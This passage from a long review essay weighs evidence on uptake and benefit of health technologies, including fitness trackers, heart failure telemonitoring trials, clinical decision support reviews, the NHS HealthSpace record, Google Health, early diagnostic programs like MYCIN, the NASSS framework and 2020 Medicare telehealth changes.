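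Pooled reviews report better results for step counters than TRIPPA did. *A Scientific Overview of Smartphone Applications and Electronic Devices for Weight Management* cites trials in which people with a pedometer walked nearly 2,500 more steps a day than people without one. This is weaker evidence against TRIPPA's disappointing result than it appears. The figure matches a 2007 review by Bravata and colleagues, which Finkelstein and colleagues had in mind when they designed TRIPPA. In most of that review's studies, the pedometer meant to encourage walking also counted the steps, so anyone who wore it for more hours a day seemed to walk more. The studies lasted 18 weeks on average, and the results were weakest among people with full-time jobs.

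In TRIPPA, the tracker alone added about 340 steps a day at six months, as measured by the separate sensor, with a margin of error from 100 fewer to 790 more. An effect of 2,500 steps is well outside that range, at least for office workers in Singapore. For phone apps, the same overview gives a pooled gain of 477 steps, which is also compatible with no effect. A few hundred extra steps a day seems a fair guess for a tracker or app without payments, though people who start out less active may gain more.

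### Remote monitoring for heart failure

Heart failure is a good test for telehealth because patients often gain weight from retained fluid before they need emergency care. A daily weight reading could give doctors time to adjust their patients' drugs.

*Telemonitoring in Patients with Heart Failure* (Chaudhry, Mattera and colleagues, 2010) reports the Tele-HF trial, which tested this idea with 1,653 Americans recently hospitalized for heart failure. The monitored half were supposed to call an automated line every day and enter their weight and symptoms on the telephone keypad. Staff at their cardiology practice checked the answers on weekdays and had to contact anyone whose answers were flagged. The researchers chose practices that were keen to take part, paid them, and gave patients scales and telephones if they needed them.

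Within six months, 52.3% of the monitored patients had died or gone back into hospital, compared with 51.5% of the others. Death rates were also almost equal, at 11.1% and 11.4%.

Fourteen percent of the monitored group never called. Among those who did, the share calling at least three times a week fell from 90% in the first week to 55% in the last. Including those who never called, only about 47% of the group were still calling that often after six months, despite reminder calls and encouragement from staff.

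Low use may have hidden some benefit. The trial's margin of error allows for a reduction in deaths and readmissions of up to 4 percentage points. If only half the patients really used the system and nobody else benefited, the reduction among users could have been as large as 8 points. That would be worthwhile, but it is the most favorable end of the range, and the best estimate is no benefit.

A German trial had much higher use but still found no reduction in deaths. *Remote Monitoring in Chronic Heart Failure Patients* describes this first TIM-HF trial of 710 patients, in which the monitored group measured their weight, blood pressure and heart rhythm at home. In that group, 81% of patients sent at least 70% of their daily readings, but the group's risk of death was practically the same as the control group's. The trial was small enough to have missed a moderate effect.

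A second trial by the same research program did find a benefit. Koehler, Koehler and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy of telemedical interventional management in patients with heart failure (TIM-HF2)*, randomized 1,571 German patients to monitoring or usual care. The monitored patients lost an average of 17.8 days a year to death or unplanned cardiovascular hospital stays, compared with 24.2 days for the others. About 8% of the monitored patients died, compared with 12% of those receiving usual care. The team estimated that five patients would have to use the system for a year to gain a total of one extra month alive and out of hospital.

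| | Tele-HF | TIM-HF | TIM-HF2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last hospital stay for heart failure | Within 30 days | Within 24 months | Within 12 months; no major depression |
| Daily readings | Weight and symptoms | Weight, blood pressure, heart rhythm | The same, plus blood oxygen and a health rating |
| Who responded | The patient's cardiology practice, on weekdays | A medical center, day and night | A medical center, day and night |
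| Use by monitored patients | 47% called at least three times a week in the last week | 81% sent at least 70% of readings | 97% sent at least 70% of readings |
| Effect on deaths | None found | None found | About 30% lower rate |

*Digital Medicine in the Management of Heart Failure* credits the success of TIM-HF2 to staff who were always available and had a plan for responding to bad readings. They could change a patient's drugs, send a doctor or arrange admission, and a nurse also phoned each patient every month. This plausibly explains only part of the difference from Tele-HF, because the first TIM-HF trial also had a center staffed by doctors and nurses around the clock but did not have the same success (Spethmann, Hindricks and colleagues, 2024, *Telemonitoring for Chronic Heart Failure*).

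The two German trials differed mainly in which patients they enrolled. After the first trial, Koehler and colleagues identified a subgroup that seemed to benefit, and they recruited similar patients for the second. Tele-HF enrolled recently hospitalized patients but had no round-the-clock center, while TIM-HF had the center but enrolled many patients whose last hospital stay was longer ago. Monitoring may need both the center and recently hospitalized patients to work. Chance may also explain part of TIM-HF2's success, because its main result was barely statistically significant, and when all patients were followed to the same day, the reduction in deaths narrowly missed significance.

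A warning can easily fail to produce the right response. Spethmann and colleagues describe another German trial, OptiLink-HF, in which 1,002 patients had implants that could detect fluid in the chest. It found no benefit, but 24% of the alarms never reached a doctor, and in 40% of cases the response was inappropriate, for example because it came too late or nobody contacted the patient.

Some of the benefit may come from the staff rather than the equipment. In *Telemonitoring With Case Management for Seniors With Heart Failure* (2011), all the high-risk patients had a nurse to manage their care, and some were also monitored over the internet. The monitoring made no discernible difference. In the British study of abdominal pain, some of the benefit may similarly have come from the paper form rather than the computer.

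More recent evidence is moderately favorable for patients who already have a pacemaker or defibrillator, which can send readings without any daily effort from the patient. *Enhancing Heart Failure Management* pooled seven trials that reported deaths and found 17% lower odds of dying with remote monitoring. So there is a good case that some forms of remote monitoring save lives. But in *Telemedicine programme can prolong life for heart failure patients*, the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research thought the TIM-HF2 service was likely to be expensive and was unsure how well its results would carry over to Britain. If a hospital bought the scales and software without hiring the staff, its service would be closer to the one tested in Tele-HF.

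### Decision support

Researchers have tested decision support far more often than the other technologies. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 122 trials with about 1.2 million patients and 10,790 clinicians. All the systems gave advice on screen, in software the clinicians already used. The share of patients who received the recommended care rose by an average of 5.8 percentage points (confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6).

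In the typical control group, 39.4% of patients received the recommended care. At that rate, 394 of 1,000 patients who should get a particular vaccine or blood test would get it without the software. With the software, 58 more would get it, or about one in 17 of the 1,000, for a total of 452. The other 548 would still not get it.

The effect on health was much smaller. In the 30 trials that counted outcomes such as controlled blood pressure, blood clots or readmissions, the median gain was 0.3 percentage points, or 3 patients in 1,000. The middle half of the results ranged from 7 fewer patients per 1,000 to 19 more. More than 3 of the 58 extra patients may benefit, because most trials did not report such outcomes, and the benefits of a vaccine or a cancer screening can take years to appear. Still, a doctor who follows the software's advice will rarely see a patient do better because of it.

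Results varied widely around these averages. A quarter of the trials found gains of at least 10 points, and one found a gain of 62. Kwan and colleagues looked for features that distinguished the best systems. They found that systems used in children's care did better by about 14 points, and those aimed at care that few patients were receiving did better by about 3. After they allowed for both features, almost all of the unexplained variation remained. They concluded that achieving a worthwhile improvement was "largely a case of trial and error." Smaller trials also reported larger gains, as one would expect if some small trials with poor results were never published.

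There is little sign that the systems improved as they spread. The same group's earlier review, in 2010, found a typical gain of just under 5 points. Meanwhile, the share of American hospitals with electronic records rose from under 10% in 2008 to 75% in 2015.

*Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues, 2013) examined which design features were related to success in 162 trials, of which 58% had succeeded. A success meant a statistically significant improvement, however small, in the main outcome, either in the care given or in patients' health. The study used meta-regression to estimate how each feature was related to success while holding the others constant. The results are odds ratios, which are hard to picture, so the table converts them into the chance of success for a system that would otherwise have had a 50% chance.

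| Feature | Odds ratio | Chance of success, starting from 50% | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians must give a reason to override the advice | 11.23 | 92% | 66–98% |
| The system's own developers ran the trial | 4.35 | 81% | 62–92% |
| Patients receive advice as well as clinicians | 2.77 | 73% | 52–88% |
| Advice appears inside the electronic record or ordering system | 0.37 | 27% | 15–44% |

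The last row is surprising because putting advice where doctors already work seems like an obvious improvement. Roshanov and colleagues suggest that one more prompt among many is easy to ignore. If they are right, the figure of 5.8 points may be too low for decision support in general, because Kwan and colleagues included only advice inside clinicians' routine software. In one of the more successful systems that Roshanov and colleagues describe, software was only part of a new way of organizing 12 primary care clinics. A coordinator who was not a doctor used the software to find diabetic patients who had missed their targets, printed a reminder before each visit, and gave the staff monthly reports to discuss. More patients got their checks and met their targets.

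Nobody assigned these features at random, so a feature may just be common in hospitals that are good at this sort of work. The result for developers is also ambiguous, because they know best how to fit a system into a doctor's working day but also have more reason to publish favorable results.

Forcing doctors to respond to an alert can be risky. Roshanov and colleagues describe a trial of an alert about prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic. Doctors could get past it only by confirming one specific diagnosis or by phoning the pharmacist. They dropped the order in 57% of cases, compared with 13% when a pharmacist called them with the same advice. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

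Trials also tend to miss the effect of a new alert on doctors' attention to other alerts, so an alert can do well in its own trial and still make doctors more likely to overlook the rest. *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System (CDSS)* (Chen, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 106 trials and found that only 14 of the 96 that used alerts measured alert fatigue. Only six of the 106 reported which other decision-support tools the hospital was running. The main result was positive in 61% of the trials, but this is not independent support for the earlier reviews, because about half of the trials came from Kwan and colleagues' list.

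Kwan and colleagues expected AI-based advice to meet the same limit, however accurate it became, because a clinician would still have to act on it. Their argument is reasonable for alerts but weaker for software that takes over a task instead of advising on it.

These trials offer only weak evidence about patient portals. Systems that also advised patients had better results, which suggests that a portal could help by showing reminders to patients, who have the most at stake. But the estimate is imprecise, and Chen and colleagues found only seven systems whose advice patients could see. Access to a record is also a weaker intervention than specific advice, because a patient who reads a cholesterol result may not know that it calls for a change of treatment.

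### Whether low use is a sound response to small benefit

Much of the low use of trackers looks sensible. TRIPPA found no measurable health benefit from the device, so the volunteers who gave it up lost none, and they may have kept what they had learned. Finkelstein and colleagues point out that people with regular habits soon know roughly how many steps they take, after which the device is of little further use to them. Doctors who dismiss an alert with a weak link to patients' health are making a similar judgment, and Kwan and colleagues accept that many such alerts may not justify the frustration they cause.

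However, benefit does not fully explain use. Patients in the first TIM-HF trial sent their readings reliably but had no measurable benefit. In TIM-HF2, patients' risk of death fell from 12% to 8%, a large benefit but not one they could feel. Their high rate of use was probably due more to staff, who contacted them within a day if a reading failed to arrive. Similarly, cash kept people wearing a Fitbit that did not improve their health. People notice prompt contact and money immediately, but most health benefits are harder to notice.

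This is also why choices that are sensible for each person can add up to a loss for everyone. If a reminder gets one more patient in 17 vaccinated, a busy doctor may well see it as noise, but across a country it adds a great many vaccinations. Some refusals are simply mistakes, as were most overrides of the kidney alerts.

Small benefit probably explains much of the low use of trackers and routine alerts, but much less of the slow spread of well-staffed heart failure monitoring. This weakens the claim that these tools "worked" and were ignored, so a forecaster should compare the evidence of benefit for them with that for a new tool before using their record to predict its use.

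Another limitation is that everyone in the trials had agreed to take part, so the rates of use they report are likely to be higher than an ordinary clinic would see. In Tele-HF, 974 eligible patients (37%) declined. If they are counted as non-users, only about 30% of eligible patients were still calling regularly at the end. In TIM-HF2, 852 of 2,423 patients declined, and by the same calculation about 60% of the total sent most of their readings. These figures are rough, because some people who refuse a trial would accept the same service from their doctor, and the two trials measured use differently.

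Relying on volunteers may also bias the estimate of benefit, in either direction. Finkelstein and colleagues thought their volunteers were healthier and more motivated than most workers, which leaves less room for improvement. Sicker or less active people might gain more from a tracker, if they could be persuaded to wear it. Comparing diligent users with other participants in a trial doesn't solve the problem. *Digital Health Technologies for Post-Discharge Care after Heart Failure Hospitalisation* cites secondary analyses in which patients who complied with telemonitoring did better. But such patients probably also take their pills, and people who are getting worse may be too ill to send readings.

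Contact with researchers can also affect how completely a trial's outcomes are recorded. Koehler and colleagues checked their patients' reports against insurers' records and found 262 unreported hospital admissions, 248 of them in the usual-care group, which had no daily contact with the center. Without this check, monitoring would have looked less effective than it was.

Finally, a trial supplies much of what an organization would otherwise have to arrange itself. The Tele-HF researchers trained the staff, paid the practices, and called them every few weeks if they had not dealt with a patient's warning. Uninterested practices never entered the trial, so its results can't show how many practices would have chosen to take on the work, or kept it up after the grant ran out.

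## What case studies of failed programs found

A case study can show where and why people gave up in an ordinary program, which lacks the extra help that a trial provides. But a failed program usually had several faults at once, and a study of one program can rarely separate their effects.

### HealthSpace

The NHS launched HealthSpace, an online patient record inspired by Kaiser Permanente's, in 2007 as part of a £12.4 billion program to computerize English health care. Patients filled in the basic account themselves. An advanced account let them see their summary care record, a short extract from their family doctor's notes, and from 2009 they could also use it to send the doctor secure messages through a feature called Communicator.

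In *Adoption, non-adoption, and abandonment of a personal electronic health record* (2010), Greenhalgh, Hinder and colleagues were commissioned by the Department of Health to evaluate HealthSpace. They interviewed 160 policymakers, managers and clinical staff, reviewed 3,000 pages of documents, and studied 56 patients and carers, some of whom they shadowed for hours at a time. They had planned to study people who signed up unprompted, but few people did, and none of those agreed to take part. As a result, most of the 56 had either never used HealthSpace or tried it only because a researcher asked.

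Officials had expected much more interest. In a 2007 strategy, they assumed that "significantly more than 5%" of people over 16 would open and use an advanced account, and in a 2008 plan they put the figure at about 10%. They listed many risks, including that staff might receive more applications than they could process, but not the risk that patients would have no interest.

By the end of October 2010, the numbers were as follows:

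| Step | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Received a letter inviting them to open an advanced account | 2,442,215 | 100% |
| Downloaded the form | 11,953 | 0.49% |
| Took the form to a local office | 3,933 | 0.16% |
| Activated the account | 2,913 | 0.12% |

The published percentage for the last step, 0.13%, is consistent with the 2.24 million invitations reported in Quinn's article in the doctors' magazine Pulse, *Just one in 750 patients invited to take part sign up*. The study itself gives a different total, which doesn't fit the percentage, but the difference is too small to matter.

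Registration was a nuisance, but it probably explains only part of the low uptake. Patients had to bring three proofs of identity to an office, then wait for a letter with a code to use alongside a printed card. Three quarters of the people who downloaded the form never finished registering. If all of them had finished, uptake would still have been about 0.5%, a tenth of the lowest official forecast. For the paperwork to explain the rest of the shortfall, it would have to have put off nine out of ten interested people before they downloaded the form. Some people surely gave up after reading the instructions, but probably not that many.

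In interviews, all 21 people who tried a basic account were disappointed to find it empty, although the researchers had told them they would have to enter the data themselves. Seven had expected to see their family doctor's full record. None of the 21 entered any health data, and one could not see why anyone would, since "there's no one else looking at it, there's only you looking at it."

Officials had singled out diabetes as an ideal condition for HealthSpace, so the researchers also shadowed 20 people who had it. Only three agreed to try the site, and all three soon dropped it. Some of the others already recorded their blood sugar in a paper diary or a spreadsheet. Many wanted practical advice and emotional support more than a place to record numbers, and they got these from relatives, a support group or a nurse-run telephone helpline. Keeping an online record was rarely a priority for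 people who also had money trouble, poor housing or a second serious illness.

Messaging was more popular among the few who used it. Patients liked being able to write directly to a popular doctor who worked part time, and a woman with cancer wrote to her doctor just to mention that she had bought a wig. Yet fewer than 100 of about 30,000 patients at the three pilot practices expressed interest in six months. The three doctors who ran the pilot were enthusiasts, and two of them worked part time for the agency behind HealthSpace, but they had little success persuading their colleagues to join.

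### The Department's reply and the closure

The Department of Health answered that the study was "a historical snapshot, rather than insight into patients' needs and expectations." Digital Health, a British trade news site, reported in *NHS PHR HealthSpace fails to deliver* (2010) that the department cited its own 2009 research, in which patients were keen to see their records and test results online. The department promised to keep developing the service.

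Trisha Greenhalgh, who led the study, replied the next day in Digital Health's *Greenhalgh attacks HealthSpace response* (2010), pointing out that the Department's survey respondents were mostly internet users who already looked up health information. Around 40% of those who began the survey did not finish it, and it did not offer the answer "I would not use HealthSpace for anything." These are serious faults in a survey meant to forecast use.

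By then the Department had already lost much of its confidence in HealthSpace. In 2009 it had shelved a plan to expand the service at a cost of up to £98 million, and it later paid for one year of a smaller version costing £18 million. Contrary to a common version of the story, some patients did use HealthSpace to look at their records. Digital Health's *HealthSpace expansion plans shelved* (2009) also reports that 437 of the 812 people with an active advanced account had done so by mid-2009. Queen Mary University of London's *Government's personal health record project fails to engage patients* announced that the researchers had not found a single person who had opened a summary care record through HealthSpace, but they had only failed to recruit one.

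In May 2012 Charles Gutteridge, the Department's clinical director for informatics, announced that HealthSpace would close. He told a conference that opening an account and logging on were "just too difficult." Paul Cundy, who chaired the family doctors' committee on information technology, gave Pulse another explanation, that "no-one wanted it and no-one needed it." Pulse reported that the system had reached 3,119 advanced accounts by late 2011, against a target of four million users by 2014.

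The numbers support Cundy over Gutteridge, provided "it" means HealthSpace and not online records in general. One of the replies to the study that the BMJ (2010) published online is about Renal PatientView, a website where British kidney patients could see their test results and, in some clinics, their letters. It had over 11,000 active users, nearly four times as many as had opened an advanced HealthSpace account. In some units more than half of patients had enrolled, and the median user logged in twice a month. The reply's writers were involved in the system and so were not neutral, and kidney patients have far more test results to follow than most people. But these patients used the same health service in the same year, so the British public's attitude to online records cannot fully explain why so few people used HealthSpace.

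The writers also thought the evaluation was premature because HealthSpace contained so little. Digital Health's *Hell-ish* (2010) likewise noted a caveat near the start of the researchers' full report, that the service did much less at the time than its creators had hoped. The objection is partly fair, and it supports the Department's word "snapshot". Patients in England later took up online records through the NHS App. But the Department used the objection to defend a product it abandoned 18 months later.

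### Why Kaiser's portal did better

By June 2008, 27% of Kaiser Permanente's members had registered for its portal. They could email their doctor and see their laboratory results, medicines, allergies and past visits without typing anything in. They most commonly used the portal to order repeat prescriptions.

The Kaiser portal grew slowly at first. A pilot began in Kaiser's Northwest region in November 2002, and by September 2005 only 6% of the region's adult members had registered. Someone who judged the portal then, after about as long as the researchers watched HealthSpace, might well have called it a disappointment. Even so, 6% is about fifty times what HealthSpace achieved. *Characteristics of Innovators Adopting a National Personal Health Record in Portugal* reports that Kaiser had 4 million registrations in 2012, which it equates with 63% of members. Kaiser had around 9 million members,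 so the right figure is closer to 45%, unless the 63% leaves out children and others who could not register.

Kaiser also had more reason to want people online. It insures its members and treats them, so it saves money when a message replaces a visit. Greenhalgh and colleagues write that its doctors earned the same for an email encounter as for one in person. Kaiser's doctors mostly draw salaries, but the effect is similar because they lose no income by answering messages. English family doctors were not paid extra for answering them. Many English practices already had record software that could handle secure email, but few had switched it on, largely because they feared the workload.

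Office visits did fall at Kaiser, by 26.2% per member between 2004 and 2007, while scheduled telephone visits rose more than eightfold. The figures come from Chen, Garrido and Chock (2009), *The Kaiser Permanente Electronic Health Record*, which followed a part of the organization with more than 225,000 members. They studied the introduction of the whole electronic record system, so the portal accounts for only part of the fall. Greenhalgh and colleagues cite a drop of up to 10% for the portal itself.

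The HealthSpace case study offers four possible explanations for the program's failure: a flawed concept, a flawed design, a flawed rollout, and a public that was not ready. It found some support for each and suggests that their effects may have multiplied. Rough arithmetic makes this quite plausible. Uptake at Kaiser was about 225 times higher, and four faults that each cut uptake by three quarters would together cut it by a factor of 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 256. If so, fixing any one fault would have raised HealthSpace's uptake fourfold, from 0.12% to about 0.5%, and the program would still have failed. But nobody has measured the size of each effect, and the example of the kidney patients is evidence against giving the public's unreadiness an equal share.

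### Google Health and Microsoft HealthVault

Two of the world's largest software companies offered standalone records at about the same time. Google Health opened to the public in May 2008 with more than two dozen partners, including the Cleveland Clinic, the pharmacy chain Walgreens and the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics. Users could import records and prescriptions from these partners, check their medicines for dangerous combinations, and search for doctors. The service was free and required less typing than HealthSpace, at least for patients of the partner organizations.

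Google (2011) announced on its blog in June that it would close Google Health, its personal health record, and a home energy monitor. Some "tech-savvy patients and their caregivers" had adopted the record, and later so had fitness enthusiasts, but Google had found no way to bring it into "the daily health routines of millions of people." Google did not say how many people used it.

IEEE Spectrum's *Google Health to Shut Down 1 January 2012* collected outsiders' explanations for the product's failure. A former manager of the product told the New York Times that it lacked "a compelling consumer proposition", while a Washington Post blog blamed the lack of a way to make money from it. Adam Bosworth, who founded Google Health, shared the former manager's view. *Google kills personal health record service*, on the medical imaging news site AuntMinnie, reports that he thought Google had basically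 offered people a place to store data and had not pushed to find out what they really wanted.

The data could also be wrong. Dave deBronkart, a cancer survivor, imported his records from a Boston hospital in 2009 and found that they listed conditions he had never had, because the hospital had sent its billing codes. The hospital stopped sending them once the story became national news. As deBronkart explains in *Gimme My Damn Data (and Let Patients Help!)*, HealthVault held incoming data until the user had checked it, which was more careful but gave the patient another chore.

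Microsoft released a test version of HealthVault in 2007 and ran the service until November 2019. It told users several months ahead that it would delete their data but, according to Digital Trends, declined to give a reason. MedCity News' *Microsoft HealthVault is officially shutting down in November* (2019) described the closure as an admission that the company's first efforts in health had failed, and noted that Microsoft had turned to selling to businesses instead.

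IEEE Spectrum reported that Microsoft had accepted by late 2010 that it would make no money from HealthVault and valued the service for the company's image. HealthVault's longer life therefore does not mean that patients liked it better. A company can keep a little-used service open for years if it doesn't need the service to make money, and it can close a well-used one that earns nothing. This makes the closing date of a commercial service a poor measure of how much people used it, and without user numbers it is hard to say how small either service was.

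*Early Adopters of Apple Health Records at a Large Academic Medical Center* lists the barriers Google and Microsoft both met as little perceived usefulness, low trust, and a lack of properly integrated hospital data. Some specialists had expected such problems before Google, Microsoft or the NHS launched anything. *Support for Sustainable Use of Personal Health Records* describes a 2005 symposium of the American Medical Informatics Association's college, where participants concluded that a tethered record could provide more value than a standalone one, which depends on patients to keep it up to date.

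### Early diagnostic programs

Diagnostic software failed for different reasons in different cases, although people often tell the story as one of brilliant programs and stubborn doctors. The test results were in fact mixed:

| Program | Test | Program's result | Doctors' result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Dombal's program for abdominal pain | 304 patients in Leeds, 1971 | 91.8% correct | 79.6% correct (most senior clinician) |
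| MYCIN | Treatment for 10 meningitis cases, graded by 8 outside experts | 65% of grades acceptable | 42.5–62.5% (five Stanford specialists) |
| INTERNIST-1 | 43 diagnoses in 19 difficult published cases | 25 correct | 28 (hospital doctors), 35 (expert discussants) |
| QMR and three similar programs | 105 difficult cases | Correct diagnosis listed in 52–71% | Not compared |

MYCIN used several hundred if-then rules written with specialists. A rule might identify a bacterium's probable species from its shape, its staining and the patient's history. Each conclusion carried a "certainty factor". When two rules supported the same conclusion, the program combined their factors a and b as a + b(1 − a), so added evidence raised the certainty but never above 1. Factors of 0.6 and 0.5, for example, gave 0.8. MYCIN worked backward from possible conclusions and prompted the doctor for the facts its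 rules needed.

Victor Yu and colleagues published the test in the table in 1979. The graders did not know which treatments came from the computer, and they rated MYCIN's at least as highly as any specialist's. The marks were low all round, which also shows how much the experts disagreed with each other. The test was small, with ten cases, and it graded written prescriptions without measuring whether patients recovered.

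MYCIN remained a research project. It covered only a few kinds of infection, ran on a large shared computer with no link to hospital records, and could take half an hour or more per patient. Professional pride and fear of lawsuits may also have made doctors wary, but these explanations are hard to test because the program was never in routine use on the wards.

INTERNIST-1, built at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1970s, covered some 500 diseases. Its knowledge base listed the findings associated with each disease and gave each finding one score for how strongly it suggests the disease and another for how often patients with the disease have it. The program added points to a disease for findings it would explain and subtracted points for expected findings that were missing. It then used further questions to distinguish between the leading candidates.

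The diagnostic program INTERNIST-1 did slightly worse than ordinary hospital doctors and much worse than the experts. When Randolph Miller, Harry Pople and Jack Myers published the results in 1982, they judged their program too unreliable for clinical use. It could not reason properly about anatomy or the order in which symptoms appeared, and it could not explain its conclusions. These shortcomings are enough to explain why doctors did not adopt it, without assuming that they resisted new technology.

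Its successor, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), put the same knowledge on a personal computer and gave the doctor more control. Miller and a colleague, Fred Masarie, had come to reject what they called the "Greek Oracle" model, in which the doctor hands over the facts and waits for an answer. A doctor could use QMR to look up a disease, compare two possible diagnoses, or ask what might explain a pair of findings.

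The new design fixed how doctors used the program, but the benefit was still small. When Eta Berner and colleagues tested QMR and three rivals in 1994, the programs often listed the right diagnosis, but only 19–37% of their suggestions were relevant, so doctors had to sort through many that were not. In 1999 Charles Friedman and colleagues had 216 students, residents and faculty physicians work through hard cases with QMR or a rival, Iliad. The participants' own lists of possible diagnoses included the right one in 39.5% of cases before they used the software and 45.4% afterwards. This was a real gain, but most of a doctor's cases are not that hard, and doctors had to enter the findings by hand, in the program's own vocabulary, each time they used it.

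The abdominal pain program, by contrast, had excellent early results that were not matched elsewhere. De Dombal's 1974 follow-up reported that during the Leeds trial, the share of inflamed appendixes that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%, and surgeons did fewer unnecessary operations. After the trial ended, both rates moved back toward their old levels. De Dombal and colleagues suggested that the surgeons had benefited from constant feedback on their diagnoses and from having to collect the facts in a set way. The later British finding that a paper form produced more than half of the improvement is consistent with this explanation. A hospital that bought the program but did not keep up these practices may have lost much of the benefit.

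Of these programs, MYCIN comes closest to the popular story of a tool that worked but that doctors ignored, though the evidence that it worked comes from only ten cases. The others either did not perform well enough or did not do so reliably outside the place where they were built.

### The NASSS framework

After watching HealthSpace and several later programs struggle, Greenhalgh and a largely different team proposed the framework mentioned in the first section, NASSS (nonadoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability). They reviewed 28 earlier frameworks and followed six British technology programs for up to three years. Their final version sorts the possible sources of trouble into seven domains, with 19 questions in all.

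Users rate the answer to each question as simple, complicated or complex. "Simple" means predictable with few parts, "complicated" means many interacting parts, and "complex" means the situation keeps changing in ways nobody can fully predict. In the six case studies, complicated programs were difficult but possible to put in place, while programs that were complex in several domains rarely, if ever, became routine.

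HealthSpace makes a good worked example because its evaluation is so detailed. The ratings below apply the framework's definitions to that evidence.

| Domain | What it covers | HealthSpace | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | The illness and the patient's circumstances | Meant for everyone, but especially people with long-term illness, who often had several conditions or social problems | Complex |
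| Technology | Features, data, support and supply | Awkward login; little data unless patients typed it in | Complicated |
| Value proposition | Worth to the developer and to the user | Expansion refused as too risky; most patients saw no use for it | Complex |
| Adopters | What staff, patients and carers must do | Patients enter data; doctors take on email | Complicated |
| Organization | Capacity, funding, routines and the work of implementation | Local teams ran registration offices alongside other urgent projects; practices had no set routine for messages | Complicated |
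| Wider context | Policy, payment, law and the professions | Strong government backing, but no specific payment for email consultations | Complicated |
| Adaptation over time | Room to change the tool and the service | Central control, with slow and infrequent upgrades | Complex |

Having three complex domains out of seven would put HealthSpace among the programs that rarely become routine. The exercise is also useful because it draws attention to the program's value to patients, which the official risk assessment had left out.

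The six original case studies include a comparison of two software products for helping families coordinate a relative's care. A small company sold the first, a website, to care organizations and did not expect anyone to need training or support. Fewer than five families used it actively. A national charity for carers developed the second, a phone app, with pilot families, publicized it by mass mailing and ran a help desk. More than 1,000 families were using it by the time of the paper. The products did much the same job, so the difference in use probably came mostly from the design process and the support, which the framework covers, although one pair of products can't prove it.

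### Whether the framework predicts failure

Greenhalgh and colleagues hoped the framework would help to spot technologies with little chance of lasting adoption, but they did not think it was possible to predict firmly which elements would prove critical.

Researchers have mostly used the NASSS framework retrospectively. Shin, Hamovitch and colleagues (2025), in *The NASSS (Non-Adoption, Abandonment, Scale-Up, Spread and Sustainability) framework use over time*, found 57 studies that applied it up to late 2022. Researchers applied it after the program was in place in 33 of them, during the rollout in eight, and beforehand in 15. Even those 15 are limited evidence that it can predict failure, because researchers generally used it to help design the program, which does not test a forecast. If the designers fix the problems they find, a correct warning will look like a false alarm.

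Almost all of the 57 studies reported both barriers and helpful factors in several domains. If nearly every program has such barriers, finding them doesn't help much in predicting which programs will fail.

The ratings also depend on judgment. In *Exploring the Role of Complexity in Health Care Technology Bottom-Up Innovations*, four Swedish innovators applied a questionnaire based on the framework to their own projects. They found this harder and slower than expected, and had to negotiate what the questions meant before they could agree on answers. In 2007, an official who was sure that patients wanted HealthSpace could have rated its value to patients as simple. The table above rates it as complex largely because patients have since been asked, so that rating is not evidence that the framework could have predicted the outcome.

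Kaiser's portal is harder to fit into the framework. Under the framework, a freestanding technology counts as simple and one that needs close embedding in other complex systems counts as complex. A basic HealthSpace account was freestanding, and that was its main weakness, since no information flowed into it and no clinician looked at it. Kaiser's portal depended on a huge new record system and on changes in how thousands of doctors worked. On those points, the framework would have favored HealthSpace, which failed. Kaiser's portal scores better on value and organization, but the framework has no weights for deciding whether that is enough to offset its complexity.

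The most direct test is in *A Patient-Driven Mobile Health Innovation in Cystic Fibrosis Care*, which compared nine clinics that introduced the same app. Patients adopted it less at clinics with more complexity. This is some evidence of a link between complexity and low adoption, particularly because differences in the technology can't explain the result. But the complexity scores may partly reflect how people felt about the app, since staff who dislike a tool are likely to describe it as complicated.

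A convincing test would have raters score many programs before launch, then check whether the scores predict outcomes better than the base rate alone. Until someone runs such a test, the framework is best used as its creators intended, to prompt discussion and ideas about a program. They state that it is not meant as a checklist.

### Which programs get studied

Nobody can estimate a failure rate from the programs in this section, because the list was assembled around famous failures. Seven of the nine records and diagnostic programs failed to reach wide use, with Kaiser's portal and Renal PatientView as the exceptions. An estimate would require knowing how many programs started in the same years, including successes that drew little attention. Reporters covered the end of Google Health but had little to write about when a hospital's patients gradually got used to reading their test results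 online.

The choice of which studies to cite also contributes to the bias toward failed programs. The Department commissioned the HealthSpace evaluation before anyone knew how the program would turn out, but its failure is surely part of the reason people still cite the evaluation. Greenhalgh and colleagues complained of the opposite bias in academic research, where most studies cover innovations that people adopted and there is no established method for studying people who don't adopt them. Greenhalgh's team had difficulty finding HealthSpace users to interview, which illustrates the problem.

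Unexciting successes are easy to miss in both literatures. The only patient technology in wide use among the six NASSS case studies was the pendant alarm, a button that an older person wears and presses to call for help. Its users often had several illnesses and needed relatives or neighbors who could respond, so it was hardly simple. But local councils had spent years building a service around it, with call centers, installers, and key safes by users' doors.

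## What happened when payment, law or circumstances changed

A sudden change in payment or law can show which obstacle mattered most, which case studies rarely can, because it may remove one obstacle and leave the others in place. If an insurer starts to pay for video visits and their number jumps, lack of payment was probably the main obstacle. Little or no increase would point to a different one. The best evidence comes from natural experiments, in which a change affects some people and not others, because the unaffected group gives an idea of what would have happened anyway. Few real changes are that simple, and the largest in the history of telehealth altered almost everything at once.

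### Telehealth in the spring of 2020

Congress authorized Medicare to pay for telehealth in 1997, and payments began in 2001. *Medicare Beneficiary Use of Telehealth Visits* (2020), a brief from ASPE, the US health department's policy research office, describes the early rules, which required the patient to be at a clinic or hospital in an area short of health professionals, with one clinician in the room and another on the screen. Congress later dropped the requirement for a clinician in the room and extended eligibility to all rural counties, and in 2018 it made exceptions for stroke, kidney failure and addiction. But for most patients, Medicare still would not pay for a video visit from home.

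In March 2020 the government lifted most of these limits within weeks. Medicare began to pay for telehealth in cities and in patients' homes. It also covered 140 more services, more kinds of clinician, and some care by ordinary telephone. Regulators also enforced privacy rules for video calls less strictly.

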